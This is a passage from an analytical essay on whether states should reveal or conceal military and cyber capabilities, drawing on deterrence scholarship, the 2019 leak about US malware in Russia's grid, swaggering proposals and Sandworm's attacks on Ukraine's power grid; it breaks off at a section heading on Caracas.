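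The United States apparently tried to avoid choosing between revealing and hiding its stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar. American research on stealth began in the open before the Pentagon classified it, according to Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020). In the 1980s French intelligence obtained the Farewell Dossier, a set of documents showing what Western technology the KGB was trying to steal. American officials could then supply Soviet spies with false versions of that technology. One of the CIA's planners later wrote that the Pentagon had planted misleading information about stealth. Green and Long think the Soviets probably learned enough to take stealth seriously but too little to defeat it.

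In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. That is consistent with the deception story, but also with the possibility that nobody deceived the Soviets and stealth was just very hard to counter. The account of the deception also comes largely from someone who helped run it.

Holmes concludes from cases like this that a state can often advertise a capability, such as being able to sink ships from hundreds of miles away, while keeping secret the technical data on the missile and sensors that make it possible. Appearances can mislead, though. Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships had better weapons but looked weak because they hid them inside the hull.

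### Copying, and revealing in a crisis

Green and Long's two variables concern whether the rival can defend itself. In *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog warn of diffusion, the spread of a technology to others. A rival that cannot counter a weapon may still copy it, and so may countries that were not the intended audience. A state could therefore be right that its rival will respond slowly, and yet end up worse off for revealing the weapon.

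The theory can probably accommodate this, since Long told the podcast the following year that the two variables were not meant to be exhaustive. Diffusion matters more in some cases than in others. The Soviets learned little about radio interception from the 1983 intercepts. Diffusion matters far more for code, as the reuse of the NSA's stolen exploits in NotPetya showed.

Long's doubts about revealing in a crisis have also met with disagreement. Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for CSIS, built a formal model of two states bargaining in a crisis, each unsure how strong the other is. They find three situations in which a state should reveal a secret capability:

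- **To substitute for force.** The state is much stronger than its rival, and the rival has not realised it. Showing the new weapon corrects the mistake without a fight.
- **To reduce risk.** The two are about equally strong, but the rival's leader is gambling, perhaps to avoid a loss at home. The reveal is meant to make that leader reconsider. In a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, the United States might demonstrate a new technology and send fewer ships.
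- **To compensate for weakness.** The state has done badly in some other war, and rivals have lowered their opinion of it. A new weapon may raise it again.

Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off more new weapons than the United States for the third reason, after its poor performance in Ukraine. In October 2025 Russia did announce tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. But Vladimir Putin had unveiled both in 2018, well before the full-scale invasion, so the announcements only weakly support the prediction.

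Jensen and colleagues disagree with Long partly about the value of a delay. They count a reveal as a success if it gives the state time to negotiate, while Long considers that too little to gain from a capability that the state can use only once. The two sides also have different weapons in mind. The CSIS report mentions the danger of countermeasures, but its conditions for revealing cover the balance of power and how well the state understands its rival, not how fast the rival could disable the weapon. Leaving this out makes sense for a hypersonic missile, but not for a foothold that the target can remove in a month, where losing the capability is the main drawback of revealing it.

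### The price of keeping quiet

Secrecy also has drawbacks for the state that keeps the secret. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive projects by telling very few people about them. Green and Long report that even in classified wargames, many players have to take such weapons on trust, and that one American wargamer called them "magic pixie dust". Commanders who have never planned with a weapon may use it badly. Holmes adds that a weapon nobody has practised with under realistic conditions may not work.

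A larger drawback of secrecy is that the rival will underestimate its opponent. Mahnken warns that a country which knows nothing of America's secret weapons may be too confident of winning, and so more willing to start a war. Gartzke and Lindsay examine the most dangerous version of this, a hidden attack on nuclear command. Nuclear command consists of the sensors, headquarters and communications through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. If one state secretly gains the ability to cut off another's launch orders, the victim goes on relying on a deterrent it no longer has. The attacker knows it need not back down, but it cannot say why, because of the cyber commitment problem.

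An invented example shows how this can cause a war that neither side wanted. In a crisis, a state gains 10 if it stands firm and its rival yields, loses 10 if it concedes, and loses 100 if both stand firm and fight. A state that trusts its nuclear forces might put the chance that the rival yields at 95 per cent. Standing firm is then worth 4.5 on average, against −10 for conceding. If the rival has secretly disabled those forces, the true chance might be 20 per cent, which makes standing firm worth −78. The state would concede if it knew this, but the rival cannot safely tell it.

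Gartzke and Lindsay sort the possible outcomes by whether an attack has succeeded and what the target has noticed. A false alarm or a trick may also lead the target to believe in an attack that never happened.

| What the target notices | No attack has succeeded | An attack has succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes likelier |
| An attack it cannot repair in time | The rival can bluff, or the target may strike first | The rival can coerce, or the target may strike first |
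| An attack it repairs | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

Most writers had worried that a target would discover an attack and fire its missiles before it lost them. Gartzke and Lindsay agree that this could happen, but point out that the target would also learn it is weaker than it thought, and might prefer to compromise. They consider an undetected attack more dangerous. If the target discovers an attack but cannot repair the damage in time, the attacker has a brief chance to coerce it. But the target can go back on any concession once it has made the repairs, which is also Long's objection to revealing in a crisis.

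They think the risk is greatest between a strong state and a much weaker one, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger side can carry out the attack and has good reason to, since disabling even part of a small arsenal could save many lives if war came. The weaker side may go to the brink of war because it trusts its missiles to work, so an option the stronger side acquired in case deterrence fails makes that failure more likely.

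Gartzke and Lindsay argue that a state whose nuclear command has been hacked will tend to underestimate the problem, even if the general knowledge that such hacking is possible makes all states more careful.

### The wargames

No public record exists of a crisis in which one side had secretly disabled the other's nuclear command, so the best available evidence is from war games. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran one for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), with 580 players in 115 teams, at universities and military colleges in several countries and online. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and roughly one in six described themselves as nuclear experts.

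Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and moved in security forces. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario. Nobody played the neighbour, so the organisers could compare plans directly.

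The organisers assigned each team at random to one of four groups. The first group had an exploit that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, the second learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them, the third was in both positions, and the fourth was in neither. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability used nearly the same words. Either attack was highly likely to succeed, and nobody knew how long its effect would last.

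| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The results gave little support to the fear that a hacked country would strike first. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. However, some vulnerable teams took the dangerous step of giving junior commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate the decision. One intended to tell the neighbour so, as a way to make its vulnerability less useful to an attacker.

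The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams that had only the exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that also had the vulnerability. Forty-three teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans included a cyberattack on nuclear command. Nineteen plans combined the cyberattack with an attack by other means, such as air strikes.

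Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The organisers had told these teams that the exploit would probably work, so their confidence was partly reasonable. A better sign of overconfidence is that just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their second plan.

The figures on nuclear use rest on few teams. If the groups were about equal in size, each had fewer than 30 teams, so 21 per cent is about six teams. Every vulnerable team also knew about its vulnerability, so the design left out the case that most worries Gartzke and Lindsay, in which a country does not know about the attack. Still, the results suggest that their worry is reasonable. Teams with an exploit became more aggressive, while vulnerable teams held back because they doubted that their weapons would work. A country that did not know about the attack would not have that reason to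 hold back.

### Where a cyber foothold fits

Footholds differ widely on the first of Green and Long's variables. An intruder inside dozens of small utilities can easily give up access to one, but access to a network cut off from the internet, like the one at Natanz, is much harder to replace. Long suggests that the target may also be able to close such access more easily. If so, the theory implies that a state should guard it as closely as the United States guarded CANOPY WING. A state should be most willing to reveal a weakness that many utilities share and lack the money or staff to repair.

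Counting substitutes is harder for hackers than it was for the navy, because hackers can lose several footholds at once if those footholds share an exploit or relay machines.

Rivals also tend to respond faster in cyberspace. Long notes that a patch can often be quick and cheap, whereas the Soviets had to redesign a fleet. Ernest Herold, a former NATO official who discussed the theory with Long, doubts that the submarine case applies directly to cyberspace. Physics limited what either navy could do underwater, but many attackers with little money can do harm through computer networks.

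Cold War reveals also depended on states being able to disclose a capability without disclosing where they were using it, which is much harder with a foothold. An admiral could tell Congress that the navy could find Soviet submarines without saying which ones it was following that day, and the claim applied to the whole fleet because the whole fleet was noisy. Proving that a foothold exists usually reveals where it is. A state can demonstrate its capability by causing damage while keeping its method hidden, as may have happened in Caracas in January 2026, but by then it has carried out an attack.

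A state in the Cold War could also gain from revealing a weapon if its rival then spent heavily on countering it. Mahnken recommends revealing some weapons for this reason. The money that the Soviet Union spent on protecting its submarines from the American navy brought it few other benefits. By contrast, a country that rebuilds a power company's network after a cyber threat is also safer from criminals and from any other state that might have been inside.

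## The 2019 leak about Russia's power grid, and proposals for threatening without exposing the means

In June 2019, American officials seem to have tried to do with hacking what admirals had done with submarine tracking in the 1980s, which was to let a rival know what they could do without saying where. On 15 June, the New York Times reported that the United States had placed "potentially crippling malware" inside Russia's power grid. The newspaper carefully avoided any detail, as Bershidsky noted in *Russia's Power Grid Is an Easy Target for U.S. Hacking* (2019), so nobody in Moscow could tell from the report which companies or control systems to check.

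### The report and the replies

The Times had interviewed current and former officials for three months (AP, 2019). They described the code partly as a warning to Vladimir Putin and partly as preparation for cyberstrikes if a major conflict broke out. Bloomberg's *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says* reports that American hackers had probed the grid since at least 2012, but that one senior intelligence official said the effort had become far more aggressive over the previous year. The Times found no evidence that anyone had activated the code.

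The White House was already talking more openly about such operations. Days earlier, the national security adviser, John Bolton, told a business audience that the administration was "opening the aperture" on offensive hacking, as CyberScoop reported in *U.S. ramping up offensive cyber measures to stop economic attacks, Bolton says*. President Trump's national security officials raised no concerns when the Times described its article to the government before publication.

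Trump called the article "a virtual act of Treason" and then "NOT TRUE". The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since publishing an invented story would not reveal any secrets. The Times had also reported that two officials believed Trump had not been briefed in detail, because colleagues feared he might cancel the operation or tell foreign officials about it.

Moscow's replies on the Monday were just as mixed. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, pointed to Trump's denial, but said that if American agencies were doing this without telling their president, a cyberwar against Russia was a "hypothetical possibility", according to TASS's *US cyberwar against Russia is hypothetical possibility, says Kremlin spokesman*. The energy ministry said the grid was well protected, and a member of parliament told a state news agency that even the worst case would cause only short interruptions, as The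 Moscow Times reported in *Russia's Energy Ministry Says Grid Is Safe, Despite Report on U.S. Cyberattacks* (2019). An unnamed security source claimed that Russia noticed such attempts and neutralised them, according to Reuters' *Russia Thwarts U.S. Cyber Attacks on Its Infrastructure* (2019). Russia could have given these answers whether or not it had found American code.

### What Russia could do with so little detail

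The political scientist Thomas Rid thought the disclosure made no sense because "publicity burns capabilities". In *US and Russia clash over power grid 'hack attacks'*, he told the BBC that Russia would now search its grid extensively and probably find any malicious code.

Bershidsky's figures suggest that the search would have been slow. The state grid company ran 507,000 substations and 2.35 million kilometres of lines. About three-quarters of its equipment and nearly all its software came from the West, and if American intelligence had tampered with equipment before delivery, the Russians might never detect it. A thousand teams that each cleared one substation a day would need about 17 months. A real search would be faster because it would start with the control centres, from which an intruder can reach many substations at once. But Russia could not tell from the report which centre to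 search first or when it had found everything.

Russia could still respond to a vague warning in useful ways, such as monitoring its networks more closely and buying less foreign equipment. It had probably begun to do so already, because the Times report was at least the third such hint in three years.

### The options of 2016

In the summer of 2016, American intelligence learned that Putin had ordered a hacking campaign to influence the presidential election. Over the next five months, President Obama's aides debated dozens of responses, including cyberattacks on Russian infrastructure, sanctions on whole industries, and the release of material that would embarrass Putin.

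Before the 2016 election, the administration only gave warnings. In September, Obama told Putin at a summit in Hangzhou to stop "or else", according to an aide, and then told reporters that the United States had more cyber capacity than anybody. On 31 October, the administration sent another warning over a secure line the two countries had set up to prevent nuclear war. Four days later, Dilanian, Arkin and McFadden reported in *US government hackers ready to hit back if Russia disrupts election* (2016) that American military hackers were inside Russia's grid, its telephone networks and the Kremlin's command systems. They cited a senior intelligence official and top-secret documents. Moscow asked Washington for an explanation, according to SecurityWeek's *Russia Demands Explanation for US Military Hacking Reports*.

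After the election, the spy agencies resisted a large cyberattack because it would expose their access to Russian networks. Obama settled on expulsions, the closure of two Russian compounds and narrow sanctions. Officials later told reporters that he had also approved two secret cyber operations. In one, hackers placed code in sensitive systems where Russia was bound to find it. The code did no significant damage and was there only to remind Moscow that America could reach those systems. In the other, the NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command (the American military's hacking force) began preparing implants that they could trigger remotely in retaliation. The implants would take months to put in place and would then need maintenance.

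Together, the two operations were an attempt to signal a threat while keeping the means secret. Russia would find one piece of code and might infer that there were others. The 2019 report may describe what became of the hidden implants, although no official has confirmed this.

### What a leak proves

In *U.S. Cyber Infiltration of the Russian Electric Grid* (2019), Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, inferred from the officials' failure to object that the United States must have had several ways to attack the grid. If it had only one, officials would have been foolish to let anyone reveal it. Lin concluded that a state can sometimes prove its threat is technically credible, because it still has other methods after losing one.

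Lin's inference leaves out the possibility that the United States had no access at all, in which case officials had even less reason to object. Suppose Russia thought it equally likely that the Americans had no foothold in the grid, one, or many, and that officials would have objected nine times in ten if they had one, one time in ten if they had many, and never if they had none. After learning that nobody objected, Russia should put the chance of no foothold at 50 per cent, many at 45 per cent and one at 5 per cent, so the silence is strong evidence only against a single foothold.

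Other evidence makes an outright bluff unlikely. Several officials would have had to mislead reporters over three months. And if Russia had found the code that the United States planted for it to find after the 2016 election, it knew that American hackers could get into some sensitive systems. But Russia could not tell from any of this how much of the grid was at risk, or whether the access would still work in a crisis.

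The leak may have had more to do with resolve. Bershidsky suggests that officials wanted Moscow to know about a 2018 law that let the defence secretary authorise "clandestine military activity" online without asking the president. Putin might hope to dissuade Trump from attacking Russia, but the law meant an attack could happen without Trump's decision. However, the report containing the leak also said officials feared that Trump would stop the operation, and Trump then denied that it existed. Russia could reasonably have concluded that Trump didn't support the threat.

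GZERO Media (2019) considered the leak probably intentional and compared the implants to mining a harbour. The comparison overstates the implants' effect, because a mined harbour is unusable until somebody clears it, whereas a grid with hidden code in it keeps supplying power while its owner searches.

Nobody has shown that the leak changed Russian behaviour. The Times had reported that Cyber Command was considering whether Russia might cause blackouts in key states during the 2020 election. None happened, and an American intelligence assessment of that election, which Tate (2022) quotes in *Transparent Cyber Deterrence*, found that, unlike in 2016, Russia had not made persistent efforts to get into election infrastructure. Successful deterrence would explain this, but it could be explained equally well if Russia had never planned a blackout, or had responded to sanctions, better defences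 or Cyber Command's other operations. Meanwhile, Russian intelligence carried out the SolarWinds hack, a large spying campaign against American government departments and companies that was discovered in December 2020.

The earlier leak had another weakness, which Segal pointed out in *Do U.S. Efforts to Deter Russian Cyberattacks Signal the End of Cyber Norms?* days after the NBC report. The threat was to retaliate if Russia attacked critical infrastructure, but Russia was doing well enough by stealing and publishing emails. Segal was also sceptical of deterrence by leak in general, because the cyberattacks promised in earlier leaks had not visibly followed.

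A leak can also backfire. CERT-EU's *US & Russia mutually targeting their power grids* (2019), a memo from the European Union's computer emergency team, warned that other hackers would probably respond by trying harder to get into power grids.

### Handing over one exploit

Neuman and Poznansky propose what they call swaggering, in which the sender of a threat gives the target evidence it can check but does not attack. The sender writes privately to the target's leaders, states its demand, and tells them about a flaw in their systems that they had not discovered. It may even direct them to a logic bomb, hidden code that does damage when triggered.

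Neuman and Poznansky claim three benefits:

- **Capability.** The target can assume that the sender's remaining exploits are at least as damaging as the one it has seen.
- **Resolve.** The sender has thrown away something that took time, effort and skill to prepare, which a state that did not care about the dispute would be reluctant to do.
- **Stakes.** The sender chooses which exploit to give up. Sacrificing a way to cut off a region's power and water suggests a stronger interest than sacrificing a way to block a database.

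The private message also lets the target back down without public humiliation. Neuman and Poznansky do not expect the target to concede anything vital, since no state would surrender territory to avoid a blackout.

Once the target has patched the flaw, the exploit that the sender handed over no longer threatens it. Any harm it still fears must come from access it has not seen, and it has only one example from which to guess what that access is like. The hidden exploits may be worse than the example, because a bluffer would show the best exploit it had, although an honest sender might keep its best one back.

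The signal works if giving up an exploit hurts a bluffer more than a well-equipped sender. Suppose swaggering wins a concession worth 20 half the time, for an average gain of 10. A state with many ways into the target might lose 2 by giving one up, because the others provide most of the same access. A state with only one way in might lose 15. Only the well-equipped state would gain by swaggering, so the target would be right to believe it.

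The signal fails when the bluffer's exploit is worth little. If the target is about to replace the equipment the exploit relies on, the exploit has low persistence in Axelrod and Iliev's formula, and a bluffer might lose only 1 by revealing it. A bluffer could also buy a flaw to reveal, since even the most valuable zero-days cost little compared with what states want from each other.

The claims about capability and resolve are also in tension. A sender that gives up one exploit out of fifty shows that it has plenty, but shows little resolve. Giving up a rare one shows more resolve but leaves the sender with less to threaten with. Neuman and Poznansky argue that revealing a very powerful zero-day should be especially meaningful because states are unlikely to have many. The same scarcity gives the target reason to doubt that the sender has another.

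The sender may lose more than it meant to, because its tools may share exploits. The target is also likely to start looking for other intrusions. Suppose the sender has five hidden footholds and each has an even chance of surviving the search. If they are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 97 per cent. If they all depend on the same exploit, it is 50 per cent. The target does not know whether the footholds share an exploit, and the sender may not know either.

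Neuman and Poznansky also acknowledge the risk that a rival will misread the message. They note that telling a rival about a flaw without making a threat can be a gesture of goodwill, so the wording matters a great deal. Traces of an intrusion left for a rival to find, with no message attached, are even more ambiguous. In 2015 the head of Cyber Command, Admiral Michael Rogers, told the Senate that adversaries "might be leaving cyber fingerprints" on American infrastructure partly to convey a message. Some officials thought the same about Russia's probing of state election systems in 2016. The Americans could not be sure in either case whether the intruders had wanted them to notice. Russian investigators who found the code that Obama's officials had planted for them would have had the same difficulty.

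A target may understand the message without being very frightened. Libicki's RAND report, as ClearanceJobs summarised it, held that a demonstration has to declare a capability, suggest when the sender might use it, and indicate that it would hurt. An exploit and a written demand can do the first two, but they do much less to show that the attack would hurt, because getting into a network is only part of being able to damage what it controls, as with Stuxnet. War on the Rocks makes a similar objection to the idea of a minor incursion into a Russian power facility, which would prove access but not the ability or resolve to do anything worse.

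It is nearly impossible to find out whether a state's quiet threat has worked. Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, observe that when the target changes its behaviour after such a threat, outsiders cannot tell whether the threat was the reason. Few of these threats become public, although China's hint to American officials in Geneva eventually did.

### Claims that nobody can check

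A state can avoid all these losses by claiming a capability without offering proof, as Obama did in Hangzhou. France's military did the same in 2019, when it announced that it was ready to use cyber weapons in operations abroad. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) model this kind of cheap talk in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* and find that unverifiable claims can sometimes reduce attacks, but not in the way a government making them might expect.

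The model has two players. The "defender" is the state that threatens to retaliate, and the "attacker" is the state it hopes to deter. The defender's ability to retaliate is strong with probability γ, and otherwise weak. The defender knows which it is, while the attacker knows only γ. They then play in this order:

1. The defender claims to be strong or weak. Either claim is free and either may be false.
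2. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to attack.
3. The defender's alarm goes off with probability π1 if there was an attack and with the lower probability π2 if there was not.
4. The defender decides whether to retaliate.

The attacker gains 1 from an attack, but loses cH if a strong defender retaliates and cL if a weak one does. If it holds back, it loses v if the defender retaliates by mistake. The defender loses 1 when the attacker strikes, recovers some of that by retaliating correctly, and incurs a penalty for retaliating against a state that did nothing.

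Welburn and colleagues look for equilibria, which are combinations of strategies that neither player could improve on by changing its own. No equilibrium has the defender always telling the truth, because if the attacker believed every claim, a defender of one type or the other would gain by lying. There is always an equilibrium in which the attacker ignores the claims. In some cases there is also one in which the claims are partly informative. A strong defender then always claims strength, while a weak one does so with probability

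γ/(1 − γ) × (cH − v − 1)/(1 + v − cL)

and otherwise admits that it is weak. For this to happen, several conditions have to hold:

- A weak defender's retaliation must be mild. An attacker that expected retaliation whatever it did would then prefer to attack (1 − cL > −v).
- The alarm must be fairly reliable, so that retaliating only when it goes off gives the attacker a reason to hold back (π1cL − π2v > 1).
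- Strong defenders must be rare enough to keep the probability above below 1.
- The defender's own gains and penalties must fall within a range that leaves a weak defender equally willing to make either claim.

In one of the paper's examples, 40 per cent of defenders are strong. The alarm goes off in 80 per cent of attacks and 45 per cent of the time when there is no attack. The losses from retaliation are 4 when a strong defender retaliates, 3 when a weak one does, and 2.6 for an innocent state. With these values, a weak defender claims strength 44 per cent of the time.

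| Defender's claim | Chance that it is strong | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong" | 60% | 87% |
| "Weak" | 0% | 41% |
| Average over both claims | 40% | 71.5% |

When the attacker ignores the claims, it attacks 77.2 per cent of the time, so partly informative claims reduce attacks by about six percentage points. The whole reduction comes from defenders that admit weakness. A defender that claims strength retaliates whether or not its alarm goes off, so the attacker is no safer if it holds back, whereas one that admits weakness retaliates only after an alarm, and not every time, which makes holding back worthwhile.

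Even the six-point reduction depends on which equilibrium is used as the baseline. With the same numbers, the model has another equilibrium in which the attacker ignores the claims and attacks only 41 per cent of the time. Compared with that one, cheap talk increases attacks. Welburn and colleagues leave open how the players would settle on an equilibrium. They also give an example of what they call "anti-deterrence", in which informative claims raise the chance of attack from 26 to 73 per cent but leave the defender slightly better off, because it retaliates by mistake less often and more of the attacks come when it is strong enough to respond well.

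The model therefore gives little support to boasts like those of 2016 and 2019. It also requires a defender that has claimed to be strong to retaliate even without any sign of an attack, and it is hard to imagine Washington blacking out Russian cities on that basis. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, 2020), which sets out the model that Welburn and colleagues build on, finds that deterrence improves if the defender can commit in advance to how it will retaliate, although promising to retaliate more in every case is not always best.

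Cheap talk doesn't endanger the sender's access, but a bluffer can make the same claims. In the example, a claim of strength raises the attacker's estimate that the defender is strong from 40 to 60 per cent only because some weak defenders choose to be honest. Such claims may add little for a country like the United States. Libicki argues that the possibility of a cyber reprisal is part of American deterrence whether or not anyone mentions it, as long as others know what American hackers can do. Welburn and colleagues suggest that a defender with a stockpile of single-use weapons might make its claims more credible by using a few of them as signals, which is close to swaggering.

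### Owning up afterwards

Once an attack is over, the target can no longer prevent it, and Poznansky and Perkoski treat whether to claim responsibility as a political question. They expect states to stay silent after spying or sabotage, which do not require the target to do anything, and to claim responsibility more often when they want to make further threats.

The United States experimented with this around the 2018 midterm elections. Cyber Command cut the internet access of a Russian organisation that spread disinformation and sent messages to individual Russian operatives. The Council on Foreign Relations called the messages one of a handful of known cases in which a state had deliberately claimed responsibility for a cyber operation and told its targets why.

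In *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops*, a January 2020 article for Defense One, the political scientist Mark Grzegorzewski interpreted such disclosures as costly signals. Most came from unnamed officials who probably had permission to talk, and the disclosures concerned operations against Iran as well as Russia. Publicising a scarce cyber tool is a *sunk-cost* signal, because the sender gives something up whatever happens next. Officials had also begun to say openly that they might target Russia's leaders and elites if Moscow interfered in the 2020 election. Grzegorzewski called that a *tying-hands* signal, because the public would expect the government to keep its word. Such a signal is more credible, but it makes escalation more likely if the rival ignores it.

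Tate, an American army officer who also favours disclosure, undermines part of this argument. Tate proposes that Cyber Command announce its attacks on foreign hackers afterwards, naming the target, the reason and the effect. Tate argues that this would be safe because an announcement may reveal little that the attack itself has not. If so, Cyber Command gives up almost nothing by making the announcement, which is therefore not a costly signal. It can still be useful, because other potential attackers learn who carried out the attack and why.

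The evidence favours Tate on how much a state loses by attacking, at least when the targets are hackers' own servers. Cyber Command reported more than 2,000 operations to defend the 2020 elections, which suggests that it was not running out of methods. Police forces have announced similar operations without revealing how they worked. A strike on a power grid, by contrast, could use up access that took years to prepare.

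Leaks through unnamed officials are also weak as signals because a government that can deny a threat, as Trump did in 2019, has not committed itself to carrying it out. Grzegorzewski counts this deniability as an advantage, because it keeps the government's options open and its political risks low. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel set up by Congress, called for a policy on when the United States should claim responsibility for its cyber operations.

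A bluffing state cannot easily fake damage, but it can claim damage it did not cause. Poznansky and Perkoski note that several terrorist groups often claim the same attack, and a state could similarly claim an accident. The day after the Times report, a power failure blacked out Argentina, and a state with hacking abilities could have hinted that it was responsible. The victim's engineers would probably work out the truth in time, but other governments might not. A state that really was responsible could prove it by describing details that only the intruder would know, though those details might help the victim keep it out next time.

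A true disclosure shows that the sender could do a particular kind of damage once, but it is uncertain how far that deters anyone. Tate's best examples are actions against criminal networks. Activity by Trickbot fell by 68 per cent after an operation in 2020, and Emotet infections fell by 80 per cent after police in eight countries acted against it. Both networks later partly recovered. The reductions also came largely from the loss of the criminals' servers, so they are weak evidence that publicity deterred anyone. None of these disclosures involved damage to a power grid, which the 2019 leak had threatened.

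## Blackouts in Ukraine and Caracas: showing a capability by using it

A state can prove that it is able to cut off a rival's electricity by doing so. Russian hackers did this to Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and perhaps again in 2022. The United States may have done it to Caracas in January 2026, although no official has said on the record that hackers caused the blackout. Unlike a leak or a surrendered exploit, a blackout shows that the intruder can do damage as well as get in. But the intruder may lose its access as a result, and the target learns how bad the damage is.

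### Three attacks on Ukraine's grid

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a power company in western Ukraine watched their cursors move by themselves and open the circuit breakers at their substations. Intruders attacked two other regional companies within about half an hour. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the intruders opened breakers at more than 50 substations and about 225,000 customers lost power. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), which draws on interviews with 23 people in Ukraine, puts the number of substations at about 30. The attackers also flooded a call centre with calls and disabled equipment that control rooms used to operate the breakers remotely. Engineers restored power by hand at the substations within six hours, but more than two months later the companies still could not control the breakers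 remotely.

The attackers came from Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence unit, and had spent 19 months preparing, starting with deceptive emails in May 2014. That October, a security company publicised a zero-day that Sandworm was using against energy companies, but the operation went on for another 14 months while the hackers learned how to run the equipment. Idaho National Laboratory counts 34 traces that staff would have had a good chance of noticing before the blackout. Maschmeyer reports that all the companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier and none had acted on it, so the attackers kept their access more through luck than stealth. Discovery ends an intruder's access only if somebody responds, a problem that came up again when Iranian hackers attacked utilities in 2026.

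Sandworm struck next just before midnight on 17 December 2016, at a substation near Kyiv that belonged to a different company, Ukrenergo. The group had taken another year and written new malware, which in theory could have blacked out several sites for a few days. Maschmeyer estimates that the lost power would have supplied about 600,000 households. Ukrenergo had learned from the previous year's attack, switched quickly to manual control and restored supply in 75 minutes. Dragos later concluded from the code that the attackers had intended the blackout as only the first step. The second was meant to disable the devices that protect transmission equipment from damage, but it failed because the hackers had made a basic mistake.

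The third attack came on 10 October 2022, during the full-scale war. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes the security company Mandiant's investigation. Sandworm had been inside the victim's network since June at the latest, and may have built the part of the attack aimed at the grid in two months. It used functions of the victim's own control software instead of purpose-built malware. The victim was running an outdated version, and since 2014 the maker had shipped newer ones with the relevant function switched off. The attack may have been ready three weeks before it was launched, which suggests that the hackers were waiting for the right moment. It coincided with the start of several days of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure.

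For that reason, nobody can say how much the hackers contributed. Maschmeyer (2024), in *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, quotes Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official who worked on the investigation, as saying it was unclear whether the hacking or the missiles had caused the outage. The only published duration for the outage is "less than a day-long", from a brief SC Magazine report.

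| | December 2015 | December 2016 | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 19 months | 31 months, counted from the same start in 2014 | At least 4 months, with perhaps 2 spent on the grid attack itself |
| Customers affected | About 225,000 | Enough power for about 600,000 households | Unknown |
| Time without power | Up to 6 hours | 75 minutes | Less than a day |
| Means | The operators' own controls | New malware | Functions of the control software |

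### What the attacks cost Russia and taught Ukraine

Sandworm needed new tools or methods for each attack. It also needed new access in 2016, because its target was a different company. (Mandiant did not name the 2022 victim, so Sandworm may have returned to an old one.) But the group kept what it had learned. Maschmeyer points out that the 2016 and 2022 attacks both involved the same make of control software, and argues that Sandworm could not have prepared the third attack so fast without years of practice on the first two. Sandworm therefore lost its footholds and some of its code when it used its access, but it replaced them faster each time.

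War may also have made new access easier to get. In March 2022, hackers cut off more than 80 per cent of the customers of UKRTelecom, a large internet provider, for nearly a day. They had prepared for only about a month and had the login details of an employee in Russian-occupied territory. Maschmeyer suggests that an insider might have helped with the 2022 grid attack too, but says there is no hard evidence for this.

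After the 2015 blackout, Ukrainian leaders could not doubt that Russia was able to cause one, but they also knew that their engineers could restore power by hand within hours. This made the threat more believable but less frightening. Suppose, for illustration, that the government had previously seen a 20 per cent chance that Russia had this ability and expected a loss of 100 if it did. The expected loss from an attempted attack was then 20. The blackout made the ability certain but showed that the loss would be closer to 5, so the expected loss fell to about 5.

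An attacker can limit this effect by holding back some of its capability. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the 2015 attackers took control of the companies' systems without badly damaging the grid, and the code from 2016 showed that they were working on something worse. But the second attack also gave Ukrainians more practice. Maschmeyer thinks there is a strong case that Ukraine has avoided more severe cyberattacks mainly because of the skill its defenders gained over nearly a decade. The Atlantic Council (2025) likewise credits Ukrainian and NATO defences with mostly withstanding Russia's most disruptive operations, at least compared with expectations before the invasion.

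No political concession followed any of the three attacks. Ukraine stayed on the pro-European course that Russia wanted to reverse, and its association agreement with the European Union took full effect in September 2017. This is weak evidence that demonstrations fail, though, because Russia never admitted to the attacks and attached no public demand to them. Analysts disagreed about whom Russia was addressing. Some interpreted the blackouts of 2015 and 2016 as a warning to the United States and NATO, while the political scientist Joseph Nye suggested that Russia was reminding Ukraine of its own vulnerability. Others have wondered whether the 2015 blackout was revenge for the sabotage of power lines to Crimea a month earlier. Maschmeyer reasons that having so many possible meanings makes a signal unclear.

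Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, suggests another possibility, that Russia's Sandworm group wanted to see how the 2016 malware worked in practice. Maschmeyer objected in 2021 that nobody would risk years of work on a trial run, and that Sandworm had never used those tools again. The second objection no longer holds, because a new version of the malware turned up in Ukraine in 2022.

### The lights of Caracas

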